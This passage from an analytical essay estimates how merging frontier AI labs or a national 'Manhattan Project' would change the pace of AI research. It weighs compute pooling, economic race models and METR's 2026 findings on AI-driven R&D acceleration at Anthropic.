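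The merged lab would be 63 per cent faster than OpenAI with the exponent of 0.39 measured for the chess program Stockfish, but only 29 per cent faster with an exponent of 0.2. The calculation assumes that the merged lab would spend the same share of its compute on research as OpenAI, which is a fair starting point because it would inherit all five labs' customers as well as their chips. A lone lab might relax and spend less on research, but if OpenAI's share was 50 per cent, the merged lab's could fall to 14 per cent before it did less research than OpenAI.

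The 87 per cent estimate also assumes that OpenAI learns nothing from the other four labs, which is plainly untrue. If half of what they discover reaches OpenAI through papers, products and new recruits, OpenAI already benefits from the equivalent of 3.9 million chips. A merger would raise that to 6.1 million, increasing the pace by about 25 per cent rather than 87 per cent. If all discoveries spread immediately, the five labs would already work as one research team, and merging them would add nothing.

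The lab with the most compute also doesn't always have the best model. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and it led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, although it rented much more compute in 2026. Pooling would have helped Anthropic more, giving it about 14 months of growth and 2.3 times the pace.

### A national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, considered a government-backed version. The United States would combine private companies' AI compute and spend the same share of its economy on the project as it once spent on the atomic bomb (0.4 per cent at the peak, or about $122 billion today) or the Moon landings (0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion).

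They calculated that $244 billion a year for three years would let the project pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. A second estimate, based on the growth of Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10^29. They settled on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027.

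Merging the compute would by itself bring the schedule forward by about a year, because the largest project would have four to five times as much. That is close to the 11 months from the December 2025 figures.

The sums Berg and Ho had in mind no longer look exceptional. The hyperscalers made $416 billion of capital investments in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. Private companies have therefore raised money on the scale of the Moon programme without a government project. A national project today would gain mostly from pooling resources.

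Berg and Ho give several reasons why their estimate may be too optimistic. A government might start such a project only in a war, perhaps one over Taiwan that would cut off the supply of chips. Heavy buying would also raise prices. Labs scale up in stages, with trial runs before each very large one, so they can't use a thousandfold increase in compute immediately. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than OpenAI had expected.

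### What a merger would lose

Forethought thinks that merging Western labs into one project would add bureaucracy, lose new ideas, and remove less rivalry than people expect. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and the project would still have Chinese competitors. China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be a bad idea, but mainly because it would concentrate power, which has little to do with pace.

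Critics reply that Forethought gives too much weight to compute. Research also depends on many small decisions about whom to hire, which bugs to fix first and when to abandon an experiment, and a badly run lab can waste a huge budget. When five labs compete, the best-run one can set the frontier, whereas a merged lab would depend on one management team, which might be only average.

We can roughly estimate how much that objection matters. Suppose five labs of OpenAI's size differ in how much research they get from the same chips, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. On average, the best of the five would be about 23 per cent more productive than a typical lab. A merged lab of typical quality, with 3.5 times as much compute, would then be about 1.5 times as fast as the best of the five, instead of 1.9 times as fast if the labs were equally productive. The standard deviation would have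 to be about 75 per cent to cancel the gain completely. Differences that large are possible, but they should let well-managed followers regularly beat much richer labs, which has been rare.

Two historical comparisons bear on this question, but both are weak. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb quickly, but it began when hardly anyone else in the West was working on one, so it shows the effect of money rather than of merging rivals. Some critics instead point to nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different reactor designs in the 1960s and progress slowed after funders concentrated on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that holds hot gas in a magnetic field. But fusion also needed better magnets and materials that have only recently become available. Funders may have concentrated on one design because fusion was hard, in which case the concentration did not cause the slowdown.

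### Fewer labs and less money

If five labs merged, investors would already have paid for their chips. If there had been only one lab from the start, it might never have attracted that much money. It would have needed only 28 per cent of the five labs' compute to match OpenAI in December 2025, or about 48 per cent if learning from rivals had already raised OpenAI's pace by 30 per cent.

Over a longer period, growth in compute matters more than the starting amount. In the table below, the merged lab starts with 3.5 times as much compute as the largest racing lab. The racing lab's compute grows fourfold a year, while the merged lab's grows more slowly because it has no close rivals. The last column shows when the racing lab's total research would match the merged lab's, again assuming that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute.

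| Yearly growth of the merged lab's compute | Racing lab has as much compute after | Racing lab has done as much research after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 2-fold | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

The racing lab in the first row could not catch up in practice. The five labs had almost a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would be using all of it after about four years and could then grow only threefold a year. A merged lab whose compute tripled each year would therefore stay ahead. Rivalry moves the frontier faster only if it adds a lot to the growth of compute, and even then it needs about three or four years to make up for dividing the chips.

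The result also depends on which labs disappear. The frontier would have lost little without Meta and xAI, which had 26 per cent of the five labs' compute in December 2025 but had not set a record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by August 2026. If the other three labs had taken over Meta's and xAI's chips in proportion to what they already had, each would have had 36 per cent more compute and worked about 16 per cent faster. If nobody had bought those chips, the three would have had the same compute as they did, perhaps at lower prices.

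Anthropic is different because it ended GPT-4's long lead and set four of the 23 records on the index. If Anthropic had not existed, its chips would have given OpenAI and the other labs 24 per cent more compute, or about 11 per cent more speed. Whether that would have made up for the loss of Anthropic is a matter of opinion. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so OpenAI might have reached the same models a few months later with the same people.

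### What the models of racing labs assume

Economists who model AI races usually find that adding rivals increases speed. Their models mostly describe how labs divide their existing resources, so they leave out the money that rivalry attracts and the gain from pooling resources.

Gan's model has the most detailed numbers. In it, three racing labs take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. Most of the model's important inputs are assumptions or come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

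| Input or result | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the race | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Share of compute that racing labs put into capability research | 50% | Imposed |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Parallelisation exponent | One half | Assumed |
| Speed-up from AI's help with research by the end | 10 times | Assumed |
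| Advantage of a one-year head start | Odds of winning the prize rise 2.5-fold | Fitted so that labs choose 50% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | Calculated |
| Time under a common rule | 69 months | Calculated |

Gan set the advantage of a head start so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, so we can't use the model to test whether rivalry is why they do.

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, and Gan picks the share that maximises their joint payoff after allowing for the risk that a catastrophe wipes them all out. That share is only 0.06 per cent because slower labs have more time for safety research, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. A lab of OpenAI's size would then use about 1,000 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for capability research. The 51 extra months reflect how cautious the labs would be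 if they agreed to limit the danger.

An ordinary fall in research has a much smaller effect. Rearranging Gan's equation gives the length of the race in months, T, for a lab whose research compute is m times that of a racing lab:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √m)

If a lab halves its research, m is one half and T is 22.1 months. It loses only about four months because its compute keeps growing, so it does the later, harder work with more chips. The same equation can be applied to a merged lab, a case Gan doesn't consider.

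| Case | Research compute, m | Length of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Racing lab | 1 | 18 months |
| Racing lab that halves its research share | 0.5 | 22.1 months |
| Merged lab with 3.5 times the compute | 3.5 | 11.8 months |
| Merged lab that halves its research share | 1.75 | 15.0 months |
| Lab under the common rule | 0.0012 | 69 months |

A merged lab would finish about six months sooner than a racing lab, and three months sooner even if it cared half as much about research.

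In Gan's formula, a merged lab with no rivals behaves exactly as the common rule requires, because it has nobody to overtake and bears the whole risk of a catastrophe. It would take 69 months however many chips it had, because a lab with more chips would use a smaller share of them for research. This result depends on the lab believing that speed is dangerous. If it saw no danger, it would put as much compute as it could into research to finish sooner, and so would three racing labs. Rivalry speeds up labs in this model by overriding their caution, so it has little effect on labs that are not cautious. Gan also leaves customers out of the labs' payoff, although a real monopolist would earn more from a better model along the way.

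The number of labs also matters in the model. Two racing labs take 27.7 months, three take 18, and four or five take 14.6. But the model gives each new lab as much compute as every other lab has. Gan thus assumes that rivals add chips rather than take them from one another, which is the point in dispute.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, assumes the opposite, that extra firms only shift a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed. In its model, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects advanced AI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

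If the pool of resources is fixed, competition can speed up the frontier only by drawing resources away from safety work, so the gain is limited by how much safety work there is. With Gan's figures of 50 per cent of compute for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, moving all the safety compute into capabilities would raise the pace by about 5 per cent. The effect would be larger if labs were also cutting long safety tests that delay their releases.

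In theory, competing firms may race or stop altogether, depending on how far they have already gone. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can choose any speed from a full stop to a maximum, while safety research improves at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both stop if they are only a little beyond what safety research can handle, because a short wait for it to catch up can be worthwhile. If they are far beyond it, both race, because a long wait would lose them more profit than the lower risk is worth.

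### How fast did the frontier move in 2026?

The best direct evidence on the recent pace of progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and progress on messier work may differ.

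METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
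| Models from all developers together | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement on Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower figure, which covers all developers, matters most for the frontier as a whole. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models.

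Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could show a steady pace with one sudden jump, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Lab rankings based on public models may therefore miss some of the most recent progress.

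METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and believes that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

To double a lab's rate of progress, its researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how well the lab's methods use that compute. If each had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Improving methods takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the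 two are equally important and the compute is unchanged, researchers would have to work nine times as fast, because √9 = 3. Cotra estimates that the required speedup was four to nine times at the start, and is perhaps ten by now because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

Any effect of rivalry is hard to see next to changes of that size. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose from 100 to 190 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, or 72 points. The other 18 points would come from all other causes combined, including new staff, better management, luck and stronger competition. METR's 95 per cent interval for the pace runs from 150 to 280 on the same scale, so an 18-point effect could easily go undetected.

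Even with better data, the comparison with earlier years would miss any effect of rivalry that was equally strong in both periods. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already competing hard between March 2024 and October 2025. If rivalry made them 20 per cent faster throughout, the pace would rise equally in both periods and the ratio between them would not change. The same applies to much of the growth in compute, because part of the money behind it came from investors and companies that feared falling behind, in 2024 as much as in 2026.

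Rivalry may also have contributed to the part that METR credits to AI. Labs competed fiercely to sell coding assistants, and their own researchers now use the same technology. Competition could have made those tools available months earlier. But a lab without rivals would also have wanted them to speed up its own work.

Google's account differs from Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. The two labs faced the same rivals and hired from the same pool of people, so if competitive pressure were the main cause of the acceleration, both should have sped up. But the labs may have measured different things. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, by the end of November Google DeepMind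 was crediting Gemini's progress to AI that helps build its successors, and its AI agents controlled part of the compute used to develop the next models.

Both companies also had reasons to care how their results looked. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by mid-July, earlier than Anthropic had acknowledged. A lab that reports no acceleration avoids awkward questions about whether it has crossed such a threshold.

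Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic withheld the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the gain. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".
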